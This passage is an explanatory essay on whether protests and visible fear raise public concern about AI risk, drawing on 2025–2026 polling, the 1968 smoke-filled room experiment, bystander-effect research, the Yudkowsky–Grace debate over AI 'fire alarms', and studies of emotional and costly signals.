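# Do protests and visible alarm change how seriously people take AI risk?

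## What it means to take a threat seriously, and where opinion on AI stands

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The harms people have in mind range from lost jobs to human extinction. Since 2023, campaigners have marched against the companies that build the most powerful systems, partly to stop those companies and partly to persuade onlookers. Whether such visible alarm persuades people is a question about psychology and public opinion, separate from whether it should, which depends on how much evidence one person's fear gives another.

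Suppose a woman passes a march outside an AI company's office and reads a few placards, some about extinction and some about jobs. That evening a pollster asks whether AI concerns her, and she says yes, though she would have said no the day before. The march has changed something, but we can't tell what from her answer. She may now think disaster is more likely, or she may think it is just as likely as before and simply have it on her mind.

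### Five measures

Taking a threat seriously can mean at least five things. The first is the probability a person gives to the harm. The second is worry, which people can feel strongly even about things they think unlikely. The third is salience, which is how high an issue ranks among all the things a person cares about, as distinct from what they believe about it. The fourth is support for a policy, which is a view about what the government should do. The fifth is willingness to act, even if that means giving up time, money or convenience.

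Ruth, a hypothetical woman, thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within her children's lifetime. That is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. One in ten is a very high probability for such a risk, and she would never board a plane at those odds. But she hardly ever feels anything about it. She lies awake worrying about the rent and her father's hip operation. She supports government safety tests, which require no sacrifice from her that she can see. She uses a chatbot every day and does not intend to give up a Saturday to march.

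A journalist can accurately describe the same person as alarmed or indifferent about AI, depending on which poll answers they report. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity. When asked whether this is likely, she says no, and the pollster counts her with the people who think the whole idea is nonsense. When asked whether she is very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned or not concerned at all, she chooses "somewhat" and joins the concerned majority. She names prices as the country's biggest problem, but she also says companies should certainly have to meet safety standards.

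This matters for judging protests because a march could change any one of the five without changing the others. If the public already thinks an AI disaster is likely, campaigners have little to gain from raising that estimate and a lot to gain from making the issue more salient. If the public's stated belief mostly reflects how pollsters ask, campaigners have a different task. So it makes sense to start with the current level of opinion.

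### Belief and worry

Pollsters have asked Americans how likely an AI catastrophe is in several ways, usually in words rather than numbers. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Fifty-three percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. These two polls are not enough to show that Americans became less worried, because one sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and a person can think that AI will "destroy humanity" without meaning that nobody survives.

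Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, using a graded scale of risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The headline figure could therefore be 17, 37 or 63 percent, depending on which answers are counted. Ruth would probably be in one of the two middle groups.

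British pollsters have used even looser wording. In YouGov's *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026), a one-question survey dated September 10, respondents had to call that outcome a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. Someone who puts the odds at one in fifty could honestly choose either answer. Far fewer people think of AI when researchers don't prompt them. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people to write down the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. That estimate is two years old, and the share may well be higher now.

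More people worry about AI causing human extinction than expect it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,287 British adults in December 2025 whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75 percent were concerned, but only 29 percent were very concerned. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Americans' concern now differs by political leaning, with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

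Most people who dislike the prospect of AI are also thinking of more immediate harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,330 US adult citizens, conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Of those surveyed, 42 percent expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, 17 percent expected it to be positive, and 32 percent expected an equal mix.

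People worry more about AI's effect on other people's jobs than on their own. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities overall, while 30 percent feared for their own job. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar Gallup figure, with 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete. Annenberg's figure is higher, at 41 percent, but its question covered the broader worry of losing one's job *or* having one's hours cut. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

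### Where AI ranks

The oldest measure of salience is Gallup's "most important problem" question, which George Gallup first asked Americans about ninety years ago. Newsbomb's *Gallup* explains that the question is useful because people answer in their own words, so an issue has to be on their minds already. Almost no one named AI in 2025. Gallup puts it in a category for the advancement of computers and technology, which drew less than half a percent of answers, even though surveys were already finding broad concern about AI.

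The Argument's poll shows the same gap within individual voters. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, and fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely did. Most of the 6 percent who named AI did not think extinction likely, so they must have other concerns about it.

By the fall of 2026, AI had risen to the middle of voters' list of issues, at least when pollsters named it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on October 8, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November midterm elections, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, but the exact rank means little because abortion, gun policy, AI and the size of the federal government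 all fell between 43 and 46 percent. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important, 54 percent against 34. The AP-NORC poll described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* had similar results. About four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about eight in ten said the same of living costs. Both polls were taken before the November 3 election.

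AI's scores of under 1 percent, 6 percent and 44 percent differ partly because the polls were taken at different times, the lowest figure being the oldest. Much of the rest of the gap comes from how the question was asked. Pew's respondents rated each issue separately and could call all sixteen very important. The Argument's voters could pick only two issues, and Gallup's respondents have to name a problem without a list. The economy also scores lower when people aren't rating each issue separately. Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* covers another Pew survey, in which voters said what they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic subjects led with 29 percent of responses, compared with the 84 percent who rated the economy very important on Pew's list.

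AI does not appear to have displaced the usual concerns in Britain. The Office for National Statistics found that the cost of living (88 percent), the health service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent) were still the most frequently reported issues facing the country between June 3 and 28, 2026.

One Pew survey question suggests that people who would never list AI as an issue may still vote against a politician over the data centers that house it. Asked how they feel about political leaders who support building data centers nearby, 61 percent of all registered voters said they dislike such leaders (43 percent "a lot" and 18 percent "a little"), while 8 percent said they like them.

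### What people want done, and what they do

Support for regulation is the highest and steadiest of the five measures. In Annenberg's survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all chose "too little". In the AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), also from October 8, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

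People may support regulation more readily when a poll mentions no drawback, so some pollsters include one. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favor. The drawback American politicians mention most often is losing to China, and Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about it on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede America's lead. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, although most voters also said then that they wanted to keep that lead. Still, a hypothetical loss to China is easy to accept when answering a poll.

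Support falls as the options become more drastic. Forty-seven percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 18, reports that a majority preferred slowing without stopping. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose carrying on. In Britain, the polling firm Opinium found that 69 percent supported more regulation, 37 percent supported pausing the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18 percent supported stopping altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

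There is less evidence on action, and most of it concerns the easiest step, using AI less. Almost one in four of Opinium's respondents said that the September warnings had led them to cut down or stop, and the great majority of those had only cut down. They were reporting their own motives while the warnings were in the news. Many Britons were already holding back for other reasons. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), from July, found that 42 percent were deliberately limiting their use, largely over privacy and security. Meanwhile, half the country uses AI every week, according to the full headline of YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

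### How the question makes the number

Polls can support either the claim that the public is frightened of AI or the claim that it isn't, depending on the question. In March 2026, 80 percent of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac polled said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied, and 47 percent ticked "concerned". Opinion can't have moved 33 points in a few days. Quinnipiac asked directly about concern and counted the mild answer along with the strong one. On YouGov's list, a mildly concerned person could instead tick "cautious", which 54 percent of respondents ticked.

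Surveys can also overstate alarm because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, either to be polite or to save effort. If the statements are alarming, these people seem alarmed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that fits this pattern. Its three agree-or-disagree statements, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, drew 82 to 86 percent agreement, while eight questions on federal oversight in other formats drew 59 to 78 percent. This isn't a clean test, because the statements also differ in content and hardly anyone opposes an off switch. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have to split a sample randomly in half and present the same proposition to one half as a statement and to the other as a choice.

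There is also a limit to how much people's tendency to agree with survey statements can explain. King's College London's British survey, for which Opinium did the fieldwork on April 16–22, 2026, included some statements favorable to AI, and people who agree with everything would have agreed with those too. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41 percent agreed that they were afraid of AI, but only 24 percent agreed that it was positive for humanity, while 39 percent disagreed.

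In a poll, the alternative offered can matter as much as the statement itself. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban on local data centers and data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules, 38 percent chose it. So a third of the ban's initial supporters seem to have wanted rules, and chose the ban when rules weren't offered.

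Most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots, and long-run, comparable data is rare, according to Our World in Data. Many of the newest surveys date from September 2026, the month in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Respondents had just been hearing about extinction when pollsters asked them about it. Yet Quinnipiac found little change since March in whether Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their own daily lives, with 53 percent saying more harm.

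## How other people's calm suppresses alarm

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few name it when a pollster asks which issues matter most. One possible reason is that nobody around them looks worried. Suppose a man reads a frightening article about AI on the train and looks up to see forty passengers scrolling through their phones. He may decide that the article exaggerates. Or he may stay frightened but keep quiet, because he doesn't want to be the only one who looks worried. In both cases he looks calm, which adds to the calm the other passengers see around them.

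Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies. A well-known argument about AI starts from one of their experiments.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited students to an interview and gave them a questionnaire to fill in while they waited. A few minutes later they began feeding white smoke into the room through a wall vent to see whether anyone would come out and report it. If nobody had done so after six minutes, they stopped. By then the smoke was thick enough to make people cough.

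Some students waited alone. Others sat with two actors who were told to show no interest in the smoke and keep writing. In the remaining sessions, all three people in the room were real students who didn't know about the smoke in advance.

| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 1 (10%) |
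| Three real students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

Groups of three real students reported the smoke more often than single students sitting with two actors, but each group also had three people who could report it. Students who were alone failed to report the smoke 25 percent of the time. If each student in a group had behaved the same way, more than 98 percent of the groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Only three of the eight groups did, which is what you would expect if each student had about a 15 percent chance of reporting it. Of the 24 students in these groups, just one reported the smoke within the first four minutes.

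The samples were so small that one more student getting up in the sessions with actors would have doubled the rate there from 10 to 20 percent. Still, the gap between 75 and 10 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

When the experimenters asked them afterwards, the students who had stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them fill in the questionnaire honestly.

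Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers about their field's future, also points out that students on their own typically noticed the smoke in under five seconds, while in groups the first person to notice typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people let their eyes wander when alone, but keep them on their work among strangers to avoid staring. If they were right, the presence of others slowed the students down before any of them had a danger to judge.

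### Reassured or embarrassed

There are two main explanations for why the students stayed, and they have different consequences for protest.

One explanation is social proof, which means taking what other people do as evidence of what is true or what one should do. The student sees smoke, sees two people calmly writing, and concludes that the smoke is harmless, so he has no fear to hide. Latané and Darley leaned towards this kind of explanation.

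The other explanation is embarrassment. The student still thinks there may be a fire, but he doesn't want to be seen panicking if it turns out to be steam. Grace's "fear shame" hypothesis is that people take fewer precautions in company than they would alone because they expect others to judge them for being fearful.

The two can also reinforce each other. Imagine three students who are all uneasy. Each hides it out of embarrassment, sees that the other two look calm, and takes their calm as evidence that they aren't worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. Pollsters can look for it by asking people what they think and what they suppose everyone else thinks.

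If social proof is the main cause, a march against AI companies gives onlookers new evidence, and some of them should conclude that disaster is more likely. If embarrassment is the main cause, many onlookers were already worried, and the march makes it easier for them to say so at dinner or write to a legislator. Their answers to a poll about the probability of disaster might not change.

An experimenter could separate embarrassment from social proof by controlling who can see whom. In one condition, a student in a smoky room would see two calm people in the same smoke on a screen, knowing that they couldn't see him. If embarrassment is the explanation, he should report the smoke about as often as students who are alone, since nobody is watching. If social proof is the explanation, he should stay in the room without reporting it. In a second condition, two strangers could watch him but he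 couldn't see them. Social proof then predicts that he will report the smoke, because he can't see how they react, while embarrassment predicts that he won't. In the 1968 experiment everyone could see everyone else, so the result fits both explanations.

The students' later explanations favor social proof, but only weakly, because a person who doesn't want to look scared has a motive to convince himself that the smoke is steam. Grace also describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which some of the people who stayed did not look relaxed. One woman said she had been waiting for some small reaction from the others before acting.

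A related experiment by the same two psychologists suggests another reason people in groups may fail to act. Participants heard a person in another room having what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some thought they were the only one who could hear it, and others thought four more people could. Those who thought they were alone were much more likely to help, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. Participants couldn't see one another, so they had no calm faces to reassure them and no audience to embarrass them. The usual explanation is that responsibility is spread across the group, and each person assumes someone else will help. That could have happened in the smoky room as well, and it could easily happen with AI, where people may assume that the government or experts are dealing with the risk.

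Grace, who named fear shame, has doubts about it. Many things feel awkward to do in a group even when they reveal no fear. She suggests that walking out of a room is a bid to be followed, and that the hurt comes from nobody following. One way to test this is to have the person announce, "I'm unreasonably cautious, so I'm going to wait outside." This should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, because the speaker has just admitted to it, but easier if the problem is the bid, because the others are now free to stay. Grace thinks it would make leaving easier, though this is only her intuition.

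The students in groups may also have been right not to worry. There was no fire, and if two other people have seen the same smoke and aren't worried, that is some reason to relax. Perhaps the lone students were too easily alarmed. But other people's calm is good evidence only if they have thought about the danger for themselves. If each is waiting for the others to react, the calm of three people is hardly better evidence than the calm of one.

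### How far the effect generalizes

The smoke experiment is the most vivid study of its kind, and its effect is much larger than average. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 estimates from studies dating from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). If half of people would help when alone, about 36 percent would help when others were present. The fall from 75 to 10 percent in the smoky room is about two standard deviations, more than five times the average effect.

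Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect shrinks when the situation is clearly dangerous. Their explanation is that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and are more inclined to act because they are more agitated. The effect also shrinks when the other bystanders are real participants instead of actors paid to do nothing, and when they aren't strangers. None of this settles whether people hold back because others' calm reassures them or because they fear embarrassment. For example, a friend's face is easier to read than a stranger's and a friend is less likely to laugh at you, so either explanation could account for the smaller effect among friends.

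These findings have conflicting implications for AI. The effect should be weaker among the public than in the room with actors, because many people know each other and few have been told to look bored. But the danger of human extinction from AI is very ambiguous, which should make the effect stronger. There is no visible victim, and informed people disagree about whether there are any signs of danger. Most of these studies also measured whether people would help somebody else, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether you are in danger yourself.

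Evidence from outside the laboratory looks more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from mild arguments to serious violence. They counted any attempt by a bystander to calm the conflict as an intervention, such as pulling an aggressor away, standing between the two parties or consoling the victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts, and the odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10 percent with each additional person present.

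This is compatible with Latané and Darley's findings, because the laboratory studies measured how likely a given person is to act, while Philpot and colleagues measured how likely it is that anybody will. On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each conflict and fewer than four intervened, so more than three-quarters did nothing. A low individual rate can still produce a high group rate. If the 15 percent chance per person from the smoke experiment held in a room of 16 people who decided independently, which is a generous assumption, someone would report the smoke about 92 percent of the time.

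Street fights are also more obvious than smoke. According to Medical Xpress (2019), bystanders intervened at similar rates in all three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town, and the researchers suggest that people respond to a clear signal of conflict, not to the level of danger. The researchers also concede, PsyPost reports, that they may have defined intervening too broadly, that the cameras covered nightlife districts where many bystanders may have been drinking, and that a correlation can't show that extra bystanders cause extra help. They counted everyone except the two main antagonists as a bystander, so some who stepped in were presumably friends of the two.

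The group rate matters when one person is enough to do what's needed. One person can publish a warning about an unsafe AI system, just as one person can pull a drunk off his victim, and in a country of millions somebody almost always will. The individual rate matters more for passing a new AI law, because that takes a majority of legislators, and they mostly want to know that a great many voters care.

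### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can, on the smoke experiment. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone. People often told him it was too early to work on the dangers of AGI, and he wanted to know what event they were waiting for. His argument runs roughly as follows.

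1. When people in company see an ambiguous sign of danger, they hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. They mistake this feeling for doubt about whether the danger is real.
2. A fire alarm frees them because it creates common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave. It doesn't work by being strong evidence of fire, since smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence and moves people less.
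3. No advance in AI, short of AGI itself, will create common knowledge of that kind, because people will always be able to dispute what the advance means.
4. So people will go on feeling about as uncertain as they do now until very near the end.
5. Anyone who waits for a clear signal will therefore wait too long, and should act on the evidence there already is.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Three office workers may each smell smoke without knowing whether the others do. A siren removes that doubt, because each worker knows that the others hear it and that they know he hears it too.

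To support the claim about embarrassment, Yudkowsky offers a thought experiment. Suppose you think there's a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50 percent and agrees on what should be done at those odds. If acting now feels easy, he argues, the odds weren't what made you hesitate. But the test doesn't isolate embarrassment, because social proof could also explain the change: a person might feel more confident in the imaginary world because billions of people agreeing with him is evidence that he is right.

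His case for the third premise is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw one three years later. If the people closest to the work didn't foresee these advances, others were unlikely to. Advances in AI are also easy to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about computers, but also that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

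Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where several eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90 percent on a test of common sense where the best systems were getting 50 or 60. Within months, a paper reported about 70 percent. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists had no real model of progress behind their confidence and had been saying what sober scientists were expected to say.

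### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of this. She provisionally accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, and says she felt it herself during the pandemic when she wore a heavier mask than anyone around her. But she notes that many people also loudly express fears for which they have very little evidence. She thinks people mainly mind criticism from their own side. Once a fear is associated with a political camp, its members get approval for voicing it and may be embarrassed *not* to be afraid. The first premise would then apply only before a political camp has adopted the concern.

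She mainly disputes the claim about fire alarms, because people often ignore them. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people accompanied by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved promptly when a person in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

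People sometimes sit through fire alarms, which is a problem for the idea that alarms work by creating common knowledge that it's reasonable to leave. If everyone knows that some people stay, nobody can be sure when the siren starts that the others will think leaving is reasonable. Grace suspects that alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unpleasant noise, and give a nervous person a reason to leave that doesn't depend on having smelled smoke. In a school or dormitory, they also mean that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. These effects all come in degrees, so they don't have to come from a single dramatic event.

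The examples of ignored alarms vary in quality. Some come from a month of social media posts, and one reader of her essay pointed out that people may ignore a dormitory alarm because they have learned that it is usually a drill. The filmed rerun was never written up as a study. But Yudkowsky's premise is also a guess about why people obey alarms, and he cites no experiment in which an alarm prompted an inactive group to act.

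Grace argues that people don't always need an alarm, and lists past risks that they acted on without one. Governments began banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory of ozone depletion in 1976, but by then smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Scientists met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of splicing DNA after a few of them had raised concerns about particular experiments, and colleagues objected throughout. Concern about climate change grew without any single event that she can identify as the trigger. The best candidate for an alarm on her list is the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed the whole world at once that nuclear weapons were real, but even then it was unclear what people should do in response.

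She describes how concern can ratchet up without an alarm. One person casually asks, "Can you smell something?" Another sniffs and says that it might be smoke. Somebody gets up to look. Each person shows a little concern, which makes it slightly less embarrassing for the next to show more. If somebody walks out, he stakes his reputation on there being a fire, which is some evidence that there is one, and anyone who follows him won't be leaving alone.

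Small expressions of concern don't always build into shared alarm. Grace was once standing in a city square with colleagues when they heard an extremely loud bang. People remarked on it and joked about bombs, others joked back, and the group changed the subject. Grace stayed worried and looked it up on her phone without telling them.

A group's response to danger can depend on one person. Suppose five people are sitting in a smoky room. Ann will leave whatever the others do, Ben will leave once one person has gone, Cat once two have, Dan once three have and Eve once four have. Ann leaves, and the others soon follow. But if Ben were slightly more worried about looking foolish and also waited for two people to go, Ann would leave and the other four would stay, even though the group would be almost as worried as before. So if Grace is right about how concern spreads, we should expect it to stall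 for long periods and sometimes move very fast, and nobody could predict which from the average level of worry alone.

Grace's practical advice also differs from Yudkowsky's. He wants people to act now because he thinks today's uncertainty will never go away. She thinks the evidence and the conversation will keep changing, so people can choose when to act, and the lack of an alarm is no reason to act immediately. But she thinks they should assume that their calm comes partly from the calm of the people around them, and correct for it.

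### Whether the ratchet is good enough

One reader of the essay agreed that natural fire alarms are rare but saw this as the problem. Mechanisms that create common knowledge are expensive, so most risks don't have one, and the reader thought that most such risks go badly. The reader's examples were Covid-19, the *Challenger* disaster, Chernobyl and global warming. On this view, Grace has shown only that people eventually do *something* about risks that have no alarm, and for AI that may be too little or too late.

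This is a serious point, and Grace partly concedes it when she says that the normal process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. But the examples don't establish it, because the reader listed disasters and Grace mostly listed risks that people had taken seriously. Testing how well societies manage without alarms would require a list of risks made before anyone knew how they turned out. Covid-19 is also an awkward example for Yudkowsky's side. On January 30, 2020, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, which is about the closest thing global public health has to an alarm, and many governments still did little for weeks.

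The better lesson from that case may be that an alarm works only if people have agreed beforehand what to do when it sounds. Another commenter, writing under Yudkowsky's essay, similarly argued that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Grace stresses that people build fire alarms, and thinks they could build them for AI too. They would choose a measurable result in advance, get a respected body to say what precaution it calls for, and write the policy before there is anything to fear. People who later took the precaution wouldn't look cowardly, because they would be following a rule someone else had written years earlier.

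She also thinks that a change in who is worried does more than a change in the technology. In her example, Stephen Hawking saying that AI is a problem is more like a fire alarm than a computer winning at the board game Go is, because Hawking takes responsibility for the judgment and everyone else can point to him.

### What has happened since

The years from 2023 to 2026 are a rough test of both accounts. Yudkowsky was right that no advance in AI would settle whether it is dangerous. He predicted that shortly before artificial general intelligence arrived, skeptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about the danger.

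Yudkowsky was less right that embarrassment would keep people from voicing alarm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which gave others a strong excuse to worry in public. By September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger could publicly warn of human extinction, and most Americans were telling pollsters that the prospect concerned them. But Yudkowsky allowed that such talk might become respectable very shortly before the end, so the new openness doesn't count against him if AGI is close, and nobody can check that yet.

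The 2023 statement did not mobilize the public. Two years later, almost nobody named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Perhaps most people never heard of the statement, in which case it created no common knowledge. But lack of permission to worry may also never have been the main obstacle. People answering a survey have little reason to fear looking foolish, since the interviewer is a stranger who won't call again. Embarrassment alone should therefore keep people quiet about AI at work but not with pollsters, yet most don't name it to pollsters either. Social proof can explain that more easily, because people surrounded by calm people may not have AI on their minds. More immediate concerns, such as the price of groceries, can explain it too.

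Grace's ratchet fits events overall better. A few people risked their reputations early, better-known people joined them, and by October 2026 AI had risen to the middle of voters' list of issues, though the polls differ too much from one another to show how steep the rise was. The gap in concern between liberals and conservatives may be an early sign of the camps she described.

But the same rise could have happened if nobody had paid attention to anyone else's fear. AI became far more capable in those years, and people met it at work, in their children's homework and in plans for a nearby data center. They may have been reacting to AI itself. To show that they were reacting to each other, a researcher would need to compare two groups who know the same things about AI, only one of which has seen somebody frightened by it.

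## What one person's fear or sacrifice tells an observer

Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, made a comparison of this kind with one-year-olds at the edge of a "visual cliff", an apparent drop of 30 centimeters covered with strong glass. Every baby faced the same drop, but some saw their mother smiling from the far side and others saw her looking afraid. The mothers weren't allowed to speak or gesture. None of the 17 babies who saw fear crawled across, compared with 74 percent of those who saw a smile.

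The study became famous as evidence that babies read danger in a parent's face, but Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out several weaknesses. Eleven of the 17 babies who saw fear crawled over the edge before turning back, so they would have fallen without the glass. Most babies didn't look at their mother before crossing. Four in ten dropped out of the study, perhaps because a silent mother holding one expression is upsetting. According to *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*, psychologists still disagree about whether a baby who looks at a parent wants information or comfort.

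Babies seem to use a parent's reaction mainly when they can't judge the danger themselves. When researchers reduced the drop to a few centimeters, nearly three-quarters of the babies never looked at the adult, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway, according to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a University of Washington teaching page. Karasik and colleagues describe similar results from adjustable slopes, where 18-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only on slopes near the limit of what they could manage. When they wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they also followed it on gentle slopes. But babies who had only just learned to walk went over the edge of an impossible 50-degree slope more than half the time even when their mothers discouraged them, with an experimenter alongside to catch them.

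Most adults can't judge for themselves whether advanced AI could kill everyone, so they have good reason to look at how others react. But they are mostly watching strangers, often on a screen.

### Adults watching other adults

Adults take more risks when a friend watching them looks calm, at least in some conditions. In *Bursting with Anxiety* (Parkinson, Phiri and Simons, 2012), 40 pairs of friends played a computer game for real money. One friend pumped up a balloon on the screen, earning points with each pump and losing that balloon's points if it burst. The other watched the same balloon from a separate cubicle, and the two could see each other's faces over a silent video link. The experimenters had secretly told some watchers to hide any anxiety and the others to show it freely. Players whose friends hid their anxiety took more risks and burst more balloons.

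This happened only when the game presented the points as gains. When it presented them as losses avoided, hiding anxiety made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected a stronger effect there. The watchers also had the same view of the balloon as the players, so the players could learn little from their anxious faces. A player might reasonably have treated a friend's worry as a second opinion, or he might just have caught the feeling.

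People respond less favourably to strangers who show emotion. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six experiments in which participants saw news items, messages and social media posts where an ordinary person talked about climate change, in some versions with sadness or fear. Participants generally thought these emotional responses less appropriate than a plain statement of concern, even when they agreed with the speaker. In one experiment, a woman whose TikTok post showed a sad face rather than a neutral one seemed sadder but 7 points less sincere on a 100-point scale. Some participants accused her of faking her sadness for attention. In another experiment, with 1,200 people, the speaker's emotion had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to act on climate change.

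Experts who show emotion seem to lose little credibility. *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023) reports that people trusted information from an angry climate researcher less than information from a sad or unemotional one, but the effect was very small and disappeared when the experiment was repeated with 1,219 people. In *Narratives of Hope and Concern?* (2025), an experiment with 882 Americans, climate scientists who expressed feelings did not become significantly less credible, and they became more credible only if the feeling matched the story they were telling.

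So looking frightened probably doesn't change an AI researcher's credibility with strangers much. A friend of the researcher may react quite differently. Andrews and colleagues expect people to respond better to the same emotion in someone they know, and the balloon game results are at least consistent with that.

### Signals that cost something

An observer who doubts that someone's fear is sincere can look at what the person does. A costly signal is an act whose risks or losses would deter someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. In the standard example, one person tells another that a wild mushroom is safe. Eating the mushroom is better evidence of that belief than saying it is safe, because someone who didn't believe it could still say so but would not eat the mushroom.

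*Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on solar panels. Between 2012 and 2015, 56 towns in Connecticut ran campaigns in which a volunteer "ambassador" encouraged other residents to buy panels at a group price. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign themselves, and those ambassadors recruited 38 percent more residents than the others.

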